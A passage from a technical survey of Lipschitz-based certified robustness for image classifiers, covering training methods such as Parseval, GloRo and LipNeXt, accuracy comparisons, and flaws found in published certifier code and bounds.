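within distance R, which is never more than R·L(R). In the example, L(t) is 0 up to t = 1 and 2 afterwards, so the integral reaches the margin at exactly 1.5.

To compute certified radii, they divided the distance into 30 intervals and used the bound at the outer edge of each. Fast-Lip's average radius for the ordinary four-layer MNIST network is 0.0160 in their comparison but was 0.0009 for a network of the same size in the original paper. The integral probably explains much of the increase, though the trained weights, the images and the method for bounding the ReLUs' inputs may also have differed.

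On the networks in the first table, Fast-Lin's advantage over Fast-Lip in Euclidean distance grows with depth. Its average certified radius was 7% larger with two layers, 63% larger with three and nearly 15 times as large with seven. The seven-layer average was 0.059, still far below the attack distance of 0.97. Solving linear programs to bound the units gives even tighter results, but on the two-layer MNIST network it raised the average radius only from 0.63 to 0.75 and took 195 seconds per image instead of 0.13.

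Lipschitz bounds sometimes certify a larger radius than Fast-Lin. With input changes measured by the sum of their absolute values, Fast-Lip certified a radius of 5.10 on the two-layer MNIST network, and Fast-Lin certified 3.88. In that norm, the Lipschitz constant is the largest entry of the gradient, so finding the worst case for each entry separately does not loosen the bound. With three or more layers, Fast-Lin certified the larger radius in this norm too.

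The direct method must be rerun for every image and every rival class. Fast-Lin takes 17 seconds per image on the seven-layer network, so certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images against a single rival class would take almost two days on one core. A global Lipschitz constant needs to be computed only once and then applies to every possible input.

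## Networks trained so that the product bound is useful

Dividing every margin by one global constant takes less computation than any other way to certify a network, but for ordinary networks the product bound far overestimates that constant. Training can favour weights whose product bound is small and close to the true constant. With the product bound, Leino and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 0.0% for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report 81.7% at the same radius for a network designed and trained for certification.

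### Parseval networks

Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that training should penalise each layer's bound, but they didn't test the idea. In 2017, Moustapha Cisse and colleagues introduced Parseval networks, which add a penalty to the training loss for each weight matrix W:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

Here I is the identity matrix, the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when every singular value of W equals 1. A square matrix with this property is orthogonal, which means it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length.

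Brau and colleagues show that a gradient step of the right size on this penalty is also a step of an older algorithm for making matrices orthogonal. Each step turns a singular value σ into σ(3 − σ²)/2, so 0.8 becomes 0.944 and then 0.995. But every update for the classification task moves the weights away from orthogonality again, and running the algorithm to convergence each time would take too much computation. The layer norms of a Parseval network therefore end up near 1 but are not strictly limited.

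The penalty also does not depend on the margins. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained 16-layer networks on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and attacked them with Carlini and Wagner's method. The table gives the percentage of images that each network still classified correctly when the attack could make changes of a given Euclidean size.

| Training method | No attack | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
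| Weight decay | 98.3 | 72.4 | 21.0 | 2.0 |
| Parseval | 98.3 | 71.4 | 17.9 | 0.9 |
| Spectral norm penalty | 98.3 | 73.7 | 20.4 | 1.4 |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 96.4 | 86.9 | 55.1 | 17.7 |

The Parseval network did slightly worse than the one with ordinary weight decay. Part of the explanation is batch normalisation, which rescales each channel to a standard spread. If a penalty halves a layer's weights, the normalisation layer after it can double that layer's output, which cancels the reduction. Tsuzuku and colleagues included the normalisation layers in their Lipschitz bound, and their method also enlarges the margins.

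### Lipschitz-margin training

A network whose scores have Lipschitz constant L certifies an image at radius c if the correct score exceeds every other score by more than √2·c·L. Lipschitz-margin training adds √2·c·L to every score except the correct one and then applies the usual loss. Suppose L is 2, c is 0.5, and an image of a 7 scores 9.0 for "7" and 8.0 for "1". The network classifies the image correctly, but adding 1.41 raises the score for "1" to 9.41, which is above 9.0, so the loss treats the image as misclassified.

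Training can correct this by widening the margin or by lowering L. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't help, because L also grows tenfold. The method includes the margin, which the 2013 proposal left out. The user chooses c, and if c is very large, the best solution is a constant function, which is perfectly robust but useless because it gives every input the same scores.

L is needed at every training step. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimate each layer's norm by power iteration, which repeatedly applies the layer and its transpose to a vector until the vector points in the direction that the layer stretches most. They keep the vector from one training step to the next, so one iteration per step is enough, and that iteration takes about as much computation as adding one more image to the batch.

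On handwritten digits, the training made the bound much smaller and much tighter. The table splits the gap between the certified radius and the distance found by the DeepFool attack into three factors.

| Source of the gap | Ordinary training | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound ÷ global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Global constant ÷ local constant | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Attack distance ÷ radius from the local constant | 1.82 | 1.15 |

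These are estimates, because the search for steep slopes and the attack can both miss the worst case. The median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. The new network's median certified radius was therefore larger than 0.97, the median distance at which DeepFool fooled the ordinary network.

The gain was smaller on SVHN. The network certified a radius above 0.029 for more than half of the test images. A modified version raised this radius to 0.08, but its accuracy fell to 86%.

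### GloRo networks and the extra class

Leino and colleagues build the certificate into the classifier itself. Their GloRo networks (short for "globally robust") have one additional output class, written ⊥, which means "not certified". If c is the class with the highest ordinary score and L_j bounds the cross-Lipschitz constant for rival j, the new class has the score

f_⊥(x) = max over j ≠ c of (f_j(x) + ε · L_j)

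The score of ⊥ is the highest score that a rival could reach, relative to c, if someone altered the input by ε. If c scores higher than ⊥, every margin exceeds ε·L_j, which is the condition for a certified radius of ε. For example, suppose "7" scores 9.0, "1" scores 6.5 and L_j = 4. At ε = 0.5, the score of ⊥ is 8.5, so the network answers "7" with a certificate. At ε = 0.7, it is 9.3, so the network abstains.

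Some abstentions are unavoidable, since any classifier with more than one answer has inputs on its decision boundary. But GloRo can guarantee that no two inputs within 2ε of each other receive different ordinary classes. If two such inputs did, their midpoint would be within ε of both, and the original network would have to assign it both classes.

The extra class also makes training simple. Since ⊥ is never the correct label, the ordinary cross-entropy loss penalises the network for every training image that it gets wrong or can't certify. A second version of the loss often worked better:

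cross-entropy of f(x) + λ · KL(f with ⊥ ‖ f without ⊥)

The first term rewards correct answers. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is small when adding ⊥ hardly changes the prediction. The number λ sets the balance between them. This loss follows TRADES, an earlier loss that relied on adversarial examples found by an attack. An attack can underestimate the worst case. If the Lipschitz bounds are valid, the score of ⊥ may overestimate the worst case but cannot underestimate it.

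Lipschitz-margin training lowers the correct class's score relative to every other class, including those whose decision boundaries are far away. GloRo compares the predicted class with only the class that could most easily overtake it. On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, Leino and colleagues list certified accuracies of 38.1% for Lipschitz-margin training and 58.4% for GloRo. Part of the improvement came from a newer activation function, since GloRo reached only 51.0% with ReLUs.

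Once the norms have been calculated a final time after training, each certificate takes a single forward pass. Certifying the CIFAR-10 test set this way took 0.4 seconds, compared with more than ten hours for randomized smoothing.

The next table compares certified accuracies, in percent. The "local bounds" column refers to a 2020 training method by Sungyoon Lee, Jaewook Lee and Saerom Park that bounds the local constant around each image. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

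| Dataset and Euclidean radius | GloRo, accuracy without attack | GloRo | Local bounds | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.0 | 95.7 | 84.7 | 97.4 |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 97.0 | 62.8 | 47.9 | 59.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 77.0 | 58.4 | 51.3 | 64.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 35.5 | 22.4 | 20.1 | 16.9 |

GloRo certified more images than the method with local bounds on every dataset, even though its bound is global. Training made this possible by making the bound small and tight. On CIFAR-10, the product bound was 1.2 × 10⁷ for the ordinary network and 15.8 for the GloRo network. A search found slopes of up to 11.0 in the GloRo network, so its bound is at most 1.44 times the true global constant. Replacing 15.8 with 11.0 would raise certified accuracy from 58% to 64%, so even an exact global constant could add only about six points.

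### A global constant can be enough

Hein and Andriushchenko argued in 2017 for local constants because an ideal classifier is flat around typical inputs and steep between classes. Their argument holds for a network that already has this shape, but a classifier doesn't need it. In the earlier example of such a classifier, the decision boundary was 1.05 away, but the global constant certified only 0.05. A margin that starts at 1.05 and falls at a constant slope of 1 has the same boundary, and its global constant certifies the full distance.

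Leino and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose that a classifier's local constants certify every point of some finite set S at radius ε. Then another classifier makes the same decisions on S and certifies all of those points at radius ε with its global constant. For two classes, the proof goes as follows:

1. Two points of S with different classes must be more than 2ε apart. Otherwise their midpoint would lie within ε of both and need both classes.
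2. Define a new classifier that gives each input the class of the nearest point in S. An input on the new boundary is equally far from two points with different classes. Those points are more than 2ε apart, so the input is more than ε from each of them, and it is at least as far from every other point in S.
3. Let the new margin be the distance to this boundary. Moving an input by some amount changes its distance to the boundary by at most that amount, so the global constant is 1. Every point of S has a margin above ε, which is enough to certify it.

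The theorem removes an objection in principle, but it doesn't show that training will find such a classifier. The two classifiers need to agree only on S, and one that copies the label of the nearest known example may classify new images badly. The product bound could also be loose for a network that computes the new function. The experiments are better evidence on these points. On CIFAR-10, the steepest local slopes found averaged 3.7, less than a quarter of the global bound, so a good local bound might still certify more images.

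### Orthogonal layers

The product bound is loose partly because each layer stretches a different direction most. If every weight matrix is orthogonal, each layer instead stretches all directions by a factor of 1. The product bound for the linear layers is then 1, which equals the Lipschitz constant of their composition however many layers there are.

Several methods make a layer orthogonal throughout training, whereas the Parseval penalty only pulls it in that direction. One uses the Cayley transform, which turns a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A into the orthogonal matrix

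(I − A)⁻¹(I + A)

In two dimensions, A has zeros on its diagonal and −a and a elsewhere, and the transform gives a rotation by 2·arctan(a). Setting a to 1 gives a quarter turn. Training can adjust a freely, because every value gives a rotation. As Luo and colleagues note, the transform can't produce an orthogonal matrix that has −1 as an eigenvalue, so in two dimensions it approaches a half turn but never reaches it.

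As in the 2013 calculation, the Fourier transform splits a convolutional layer into one small matrix per frequency. The layer preserves length if each of these matrices is orthogonal. The drawback is that every such layer has to compute a Fourier transform and its inverse, even after training.

LipNeXt avoids this computation. Hu and colleagues start with orthogonal matrices and multiply them at each training step by exp(A), where A again satisfies Aᵀ = −A. The exponential of such a matrix is orthogonal, so the product stays orthogonal. Because training steps are small, the first few terms of the series I + A + A²/2 + … approximate exp(A) accurately enough. A correction that takes more computation removes the accumulated errors once per pass through the data. Training uses low-precision arithmetic, so the layers are orthogonal only up to rounding.

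LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapping around at its edges, preserves all lengths only if its filter has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. They therefore shift some channels by one pixel in each direction and use orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%.

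### Sorting activations

Orthogonal layers don't stop ReLUs from discarding part of a change when they are off. In 2018, Todd Huster and colleagues warned that layer-by-layer bounds might be too loose for certification, and they got poor results on MNIST when they penalised the weight norms of a two-layer network. In 2019, Cem Anil, James Lucas and Roger Grosse showed that a ReLU network with layer norms of at most 1 can't represent the absolute value |x|, even though the Lipschitz constant of |x| is only 1.

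The slope of |x| has size 1 on both sides of zero. To match it, a network with layer norms of at most 1 must preserve the length of every change in x through each layer. A ReLU that is off would remove part of the change, so every ReLU that the change reaches has to stay on. If they all stay on across an interval around zero, the network is linear there and cannot reproduce the kink in |x|. The usual formula, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), needs two layers of norm √2. Reducing both norms to 1 turns the function into |x|/2, which halves the margin.

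Anil and colleagues replaced ReLUs with activation functions that sort their inputs. The simplest, MinMax, takes two numbers and returns the larger followed by the smaller. Because it only reorders numbers, it doesn't shrink small changes to its inputs. To compute |x|, the first layer produces x/√2 and −x/√2, MinMax sorts them into |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2. Both layers have norm 1, so the product bound is 1, which is the exact Lipschitz constant of |x|.

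With MinMax activations, GloRo's certified accuracy on MNIST at radius 1.58 was 62.8%, compared with 51.9% for the best ReLU version. Anil and colleagues proved that networks with sorting activations and suitably limited weights can approximate any Lipschitz function with a single output. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof uses the maximum norm and doesn't carry over directly to Euclidean distance.

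ReLUs can work if the layer also has a shortcut that adds its input to its output. For instance, x + 2·ReLU(−x) equals |x|. Bounding the two terms separately gives a Lipschitz bound of 3, but some layers are designed so that analysing the sum as a whole guarantees a bound of 1. In 2025, Davide Murari and colleagues proved that ReLU networks with such shortcuts can approximate any function with one output and Lipschitz constant 1 on a bounded, closed set of inputs.

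### The best reported certified accuracies

LipNeXt has the highest published figures at most radii. The table compares it with BRONet, an orthogonal network that Bo-Han Lai and colleagues published in 2025, and LiResNet, an earlier design. All radii are Euclidean, and the last two columns are percentages.

| Dataset | Radius | Network | Weights | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
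| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | BRONet | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | BRONet | 68 million | 87.2 | 54.5 |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | BRONet | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| ImageNet | 1 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0 | 22.4 |
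| ImageNet | 1 | LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8 | 14.2 |

The CIFAR-10 networks and the BRONet for ImageNet were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model. These additional images raised the certified accuracy of a LipNeXt with 256 million weights from 73.2% to 79.2% on CIFAR-10 at 36/255. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so the number of images needed for further gains grows quickly.

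On ImageNet at radius 36/255, LipNeXt's certified accuracy was only half a percentage point higher than BRONet's. LipNeXt had 23 times as many weights but was trained without generated images. Size helped more at radius 1, where making a 32-layer LipNeXt four times as wide raised its certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0% in tests with 400 ImageNet classes.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names these networks and randomized smoothing together as the state of the art for Euclidean distance, but which one performs better depends on the radius. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, smoothing certified 64.2% in the 2021 comparison with GloRo, and LipNeXt now certifies 81.7%. That lead may be partly due to the age of the smoothing result, since researchers seldom test smoothing at such a small radius.

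Smoothing does better at larger radii. Certified accuracy can't rise as the radius grows, so the LipNeXt that certifies 55.8% at 108/255 (about 0.42) can certify at most 55.8% at 0.5. Hadi Salman and colleagues reached 63% at 0.5 with smoothing in 2019, though a LipNeXt trained for that radius might do better. On ImageNet at radius 1, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified 37% with smoothing in 2019, compared with LipNeXt's 22.4%.

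Lipschitz networks are still faster to certify than networks that use randomized smoothing, and their certificates hold with certainty. Hu and colleagues point out that smoothing takes so much computation that most tests of it have used at most 1,000 images.

### Lost accuracy and the maximum norm

Training for certificates lowers accuracy on unaltered images. GloRo's CIFAR-10 network classified 77.0% of them correctly, compared with 85.7% for the same architecture with standard training. On ImageNet, the two-billion-weight LipNeXt gets 57.0%, while an ordinary ResNet-50 with about 25 million weights gets roughly 76%. Training for radius 1 lowers accuracy by another 16 points.

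The accuracy lost under a Lipschitz limit is more likely to come from demanding large margins relative to the constant, and from the difficulty of training these networks, than from the limit itself. Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, argue that the limit makes some loss inevitable, because no function with constant 1 can fit 1/x between 0.5 and 1, where the slope reaches 4 in magnitude. Their example requires the output to equal 1/x, but a classifier only has to rank its scores correctly, and dividing all of them by 4 changes no decision.

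The certificates are also weak in the maximum norm, where a Euclidean radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10 guarantees less than one grey level. Leino and colleagues found that the product bound is also loose when computed directly in the maximum norm. Tsuzuku and colleagues acknowledged that their certificates are weak in this norm. Their median radius of 1.02 on MNIST converts to 0.036, while a method that needs more computation certified a radius of 0.1 for over 94% of images on the same network design.

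Liang and Huang attacked the best CIFAR-10 network from *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, which has orthogonal convolutions and sorting activations. When every colour value could change by up to 8/255, its accuracy fell to 8.4%. The best adversarially trained networks of the time kept about 59.5%, although without a proof. The test was hard for this network because changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 has a Euclidean size of 1.74, twelve times the radius of 36/255 that such networks usually target. Still, the result shows that a Euclidean guarantee is weak evidence of robustness to attacks of this kind.

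### Are small layer norms necessary or effective?

Liang and Huang conclude that small layer norms may be neither necessary nor effective for robustness. They prove two results against necessity. First, a ReLU network can have arbitrarily large layer norms and a Lipschitz constant of 0. For instance, ReLU(−M·ReLU(Mx)) is zero for every x and every positive number M. Second, if the classes are more than 2ε apart, a network can be correct and robust at radius ε on all the data and still have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant, because its steep parts can lie where there are no data.

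In their experiments, penalising norms improved accuracy on new images but slightly reduced robustness to attacks, and adversarially trained networks had layer norms at least as large as those of ordinary networks. The SVHN results for Parseval networks are consistent with these findings.

These findings are convincing evidence against penalizing norms alone, because such a penalty can shrink the margins along with the Lipschitz constant and so fail to increase the certified radius. The findings don't count against GloRo or Lipschitz-margin training, where the loss rewards a large margin relative to the constant. A network with large norms may well be robust too, but the product bound can't prove it.

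### Attention has no finite global constant

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, pose a more basic problem. They represent their input as a list of vectors called tokens. An attention layer multiplies the tokens by learned matrices and replaces each token with a weighted average of the results. In standard attention, the weights are a softmax of dot products between tokens, so the tokens help to set the weights that multiply them, and the layer gets steeper as the tokens get larger.

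An example with three tokens shows this. Let each token be a single number and each learned matrix be 1, and let the tokens be 0, t and −t. All dot products with the first token are zero, so its output is the plain average, 0. If the first token rises by a small amount δ, its dot products with the others become about δt and −δt. The weights then tilt towards t, and the output rises by about

δ · (1 + 2t²) / 3

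The slope is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. No finite constant bounds the slope for every t, so the layer has no global Lipschitz constant and the network has no product bound. The layer does have a finite Lipschitz constant on any bounded set of inputs, but that constant can grow with the square of the tokens' size.

In 2021, Hyunjik Kim, George Papamakarios and Andriy Mnih replaced the dot product in self-attention with the negative squared distance between transformed tokens. This gives the layer a finite Lipschitz constant, but the bound grows with the number of tokens. Other researchers rescale the attention scores during training. LipsFormer, from 2023, uses a scaled cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between tokens and not on their length. It also replaces the standard layer normalisation, because that can magnify changes without limit when a token's entries are nearly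 equal.

These designs have mainly served to stabilize training. Brau and colleagues wrote in their October 2026 tutorial that they knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt uses the overall layout of recent transformer-like image networks, but it mixes information between positions by shifting channels instead of using attention.

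## Whether the computed bound is really an upper bound

The certified accuracy of a Lipschitz-trained network depends on a bound that a program computes. Even when the theorem behind the program is correct, the computed bound can be below the true Lipschitz constant. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that three flaws in the published code for GloRo networks produce false certificates. They then wrote a replacement and proved its code correct.

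### What the verified certifier proves

The replacement is a program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what must hold before and after each procedure runs, and Dafny checks that the code meets those conditions for every possible input. The main condition here is that if the program certifies a list of scores and a radius e, then for every input that produces those scores, no input within Euclidean distance e of it gets a different decision.

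The program first bounds the cross-Lipschitz constant for every pair of classes, which it has to do only once per network. It uses the product bound, with the length of the difference between the two classes' output weights as the last factor. It then checks that each margin exceeds e times the bound for that pair.

The proof takes some standard facts of linear algebra as axioms, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It covers only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and it treats the network as if it computed with exact real numbers.

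### Flaws in the GloRo code

Leino and colleagues find layer norms by power iteration, rescaling the vector to length 1 at every step. To avoid dividing by zero, their code adds 10⁻⁹ to the length before dividing. If a layer's weights are so small that the length is well below 10⁻⁹, the vector shrinks at every step, and the code underestimates the norm.

Tobler and colleagues exploited this with an ordinary digit classifier. They repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last layer, which leaves its decisions essentially unchanged. The GloRo code then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58, compared with 62.8% for the best GloRo network. An attack found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the images the code had certified.

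The code also mishandles ties. When it computes the score of ⊥, it leaves out every class tied with the winner instead of only the winner. If all the scores are equal, no other class is left to compare, and the code certifies the input at any radius even though the input lies on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can find such an input by gradient descent.

The last flaw comes from rounding in floating-point arithmetic. With weights around 10⁻³⁸, the computed Lipschitz constant rounds to zero, and the code certifies everything. The verified program avoids this by calculating with exact fractions.

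### Power iteration approaches the norm from below

Even a correct implementation of power iteration can return a value too low to be an upper bound. Power iteration estimates the spectral norm of a weight matrix M, which is the largest factor by which M stretches any vector. Its estimate is ‖Mv‖/‖v‖, the factor by which M stretches the current vector v. In exact arithmetic, this estimate is never too high, and it is too low until v points in a direction that M stretches most.

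The matrix that multiplies x₁ by 3 and x₂ by 2 has norm 3. For this matrix, the table compares power iteration, started from the vector (0.1, 1), with Gram iteration, which the verified certifier uses.

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.012 | 3.606 |
| 1 | 2.059 | 3.138 |
| 2 | 2.241 | 3.014 |
| 3 | 2.612 | 3.0003 |
| 6 | 2.995 | 3.0000 |

Suppose the margin is the first output of this matrix, 3x₁, and the input is (1, 0). The decision boundary is then at distance 1, but stopping power iteration after two steps would certify a radius of 3/2.241, or 1.34. Starting from (0, 1) would be worse, because the estimate would stay at 2 at every step.

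Errors multiply in a deep network: if each of eight layer norms is 1% too low, their product is nearly 8% too low. The product bound is often loose enough to stay above the true Lipschitz constant despite an error of that size, but not always, and the more training tightens the bound, the less room there is for error. Avant and Morgansen also use power iteration for their local bounds on AlexNet and VGG-16, because the matrices are too large to store. Their theorem guarantees an upper bound, but the computed number is one only if the iteration has converged.

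### Computing the norm from above

Gram iteration, which Blaise Delattre and colleagues introduced for convolutional layers in 2023, replaces M with MᵀM at each step, which squares the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is never smaller than the spectral norm. After n steps, the 2ⁿ-th root of the Frobenius norm is therefore an upper bound on the original matrix's spectral norm. In the example, the diagonal entries go from 3 and 2 to 9 and 4, then to 81 and 16. The larger entry soon accounts for nearly all of the Frobenius norm, so the bound approaches the true value of 3.

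Because the entries grow so quickly, the verified program divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm at each step and truncates the results to 16 decimal places. It then adds a bound on the norm of what it cut off. It also approximates square roots from above, using Heron's method, which replaces a guess r for √x with the average of r and x/r. For √2, starting from 2, the guesses are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.414216, all above the true value of 1.414214.

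In *Fantastic Four*, Singla and Feizi (2019) proved an upper bound on a convolutional layer's spectral norm that needs only the filter weights. They arrange the weights into a matrix in four ways and multiply the smallest of the four spectral norms by √(hw), where h and w are the filter's height and width. A popular shortcut uses one of these arrangements without the factor √(hw), and it can underestimate the layer's norm.

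Without the factor, the bound would be too small for the earlier filter that subtracts each number's left-hand neighbour. The filter's weights, 1 and −1, form a vector of length √2, but the filter's norm is 2. With h = 1 and w = 2, the factor is √2, so the bound is exactly 2.

In the first layer of a ResNet-18, the exact norm is 15.92 and the bound is 28.89, while the shortcut would give only 4.1. For the other layers that Singla and Feizi list, the bound is at most about 1.55 times the exact norm. Their proof assumes a stride of 1 and images that wrap around at the edges. But the bound doesn't depend on the size of the image, so it also covers zero padding. It holds for larger strides too, because they only drop some of the outputs. The program must still make sure it doesn't underestimate the four matrix norms.

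### What the verified certifier costs

Tobler and colleagues trained three networks with the GloRo method and certified them with both the GloRo code and the verified program. Fashion MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing. The fourth column shows how many percentage points lower the certified accuracy is with the verified program than with the GloRo code.

| Dataset and radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Loss | Time to compute the bounds |
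|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | 0.01 | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | 0.03 | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% | 0.22 | 19 hours |

After that, certifying an image takes about 8 milliseconds on a laptop. The small losses suggest that the flaws in the GloRo code hardly matter for networks that nobody has tampered with. The restriction to simple networks causes a much larger loss. At the time, the best unverified result on CIFAR-10 at this radius was 78.1%, from a more advanced design.

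Arithmetic with exact fractions takes up much of the running time. In a 2026 follow-up, Murray ran Gram iteration in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and kept track of the rounding error. This was orders of magnitude faster, and he proved that the result is still never below the true norm.

### Rounding inside the network

The verified certifier calculates exactly, but the network it certifies usually runs in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. Murray searched for false certificates caused by this mismatch and found them for all three networks, at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the radii in the table, an attack found none among the certified test images.

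An attacker who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added 1,000,000 to the bias of every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and adjusted the output biases to cancel the effect. In exact arithmetic the scores barely change, and biases don't affect the Lipschitz constants. But 32-bit numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding errors become large compared with the margins.

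The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 at radius 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found an image within the radius that the network classified differently. The same method produced 370 false certificates on the CIFAR-10 network, or 7.9% of those issued.

No larger Lipschitz constant would fix this, because a function with rounding has jumps, as Goodfellow pointed out in his criticism of CLEVER. Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and bounds the rounding error separately. The margin must satisfy

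margin − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

where E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the image itself and E₂ bounds it everywhere in the ball of radius ε. This check rejects every certificate that Murray had refuted, and only the CIFAR-10 network loses much certified accuracy. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, another proof tool, but the certifier he tested is a separate Python program without a proof of its code.

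### Max-pooling with overlapping windows

Szegedy and colleagues made a mathematical error in their 2013 analysis of AlexNet. They assumed that max-pooling never enlarges a change in its input, which is false when the pooling windows overlap.

AlexNet's max-pooling layers use 3 by 3 windows placed two positions apart. Four windows fit in a 5 by 5 grid, and all of them contain the central value. If that value is 1 and all the others are 0, the layer outputs four 1s. Raising the central value by 0.1 raises all four outputs by 0.1, so the Euclidean change in the output is √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2, twice the change in the input.

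Avant and Morgansen prove that the Lipschitz constant of a max-pooling layer is the square root of the largest number of windows that share an input. For square windows of width k placed s positions apart, that number is k/s, rounded up and then squared. With k = 3 and s = 2 it is 4, so the constant is 2. They add that the literature sometimes overlooks this effect of overlapping windows.

AlexNet has three of these layers, so the corrected product bound is 2³ = 8 times as large, about 6.3 million instead of 792,792. With the margin of 10 assumed earlier, the certified radius falls from 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. The original product is so loose that it probably still exceeds the true constant, but the 2013 argument does not prove that it does.

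### The invalid version of LipSDP

LipSDP-Network, the tightest version of Fazlyab and colleagues' LipSDP, added constraints for every pair of neurons, about half a million pairs in a network with 1,000 neurons. Pauli, Koch and colleagues showed in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) that these extra constraints are false.

As before, aᵢ and bᵢ are the changes in the input and output of neuron i. The condition for a single ReLU, bᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) ≥ 0, is correct. The paired version assumed that the same holds for differences between neurons:

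(bᵢ − bⱼ) · ((aᵢ − aⱼ) − (bᵢ − bⱼ)) ≥ 0

Suppose the input of one ReLU rises from −1.5 to 0 and that of another from 0 to 1. The input changes are 1.5 and 1, and the output changes are 0 and 1. The left-hand side is then (−1) × (0.5 + 1) = −1.5, which violates the condition. (Pauli and colleagues use the same numbers but give twice this quantity as −2 instead of −3. Only the sign matters here.) The assumption fails because the change in a neuron's output depends on the input's starting value as well as on how much the input changes.

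The resulting bound can be wrong by any factor. Pauli and colleagues give a network with one input and two hidden units:

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5

Its graph resembles a cosine near zero, and its steepest slope is about 0.93. Changing x changes the inputs of both units equally, so aᵢ − aⱼ = 0. The false condition then becomes −(bᵢ − bⱼ)² ≥ 0, which forces both outputs to change equally too. If that were true, f would be constant, so the program accepts any positive number, however small, as an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. Dividing a margin by a small enough bound would certify an arbitrarily large radius.

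The versions with one multiplier per neuron or one per layer remain valid because they use only the single-neuron condition. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses only single-neuron multipliers to avoid the counterexample.

Constraints that link neurons can also be valid if correctly derived. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024) derives valid ones for ReLUs, and its full set lowers the bound for one small network from 1.2528 to 1.1817.

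### Why CLEVER's error has no such repair

A program can fix these errors by using upper bounds on the matrix norms, multiplying by the correct pooling constant and leaving out the false constraints. The bound it computes will then hold for every input. These fixes may make the computation slower or the bound looser, but they don't require assumptions about unexamined parts of the network.

Power iteration and CLEVER can both underestimate the true constant. Power iteration works on a known matrix, whose norm Gram iteration can bound from above, but CLEVER uses only a random sample of gradients, which cannot bound the largest gradient norm. Someone could implement CLEVER in Dafny and prove that it fits its curve correctly, but they could not prove that the fitted endpoint is always at least the local Lipschitz constant, because for some networks it is lower.
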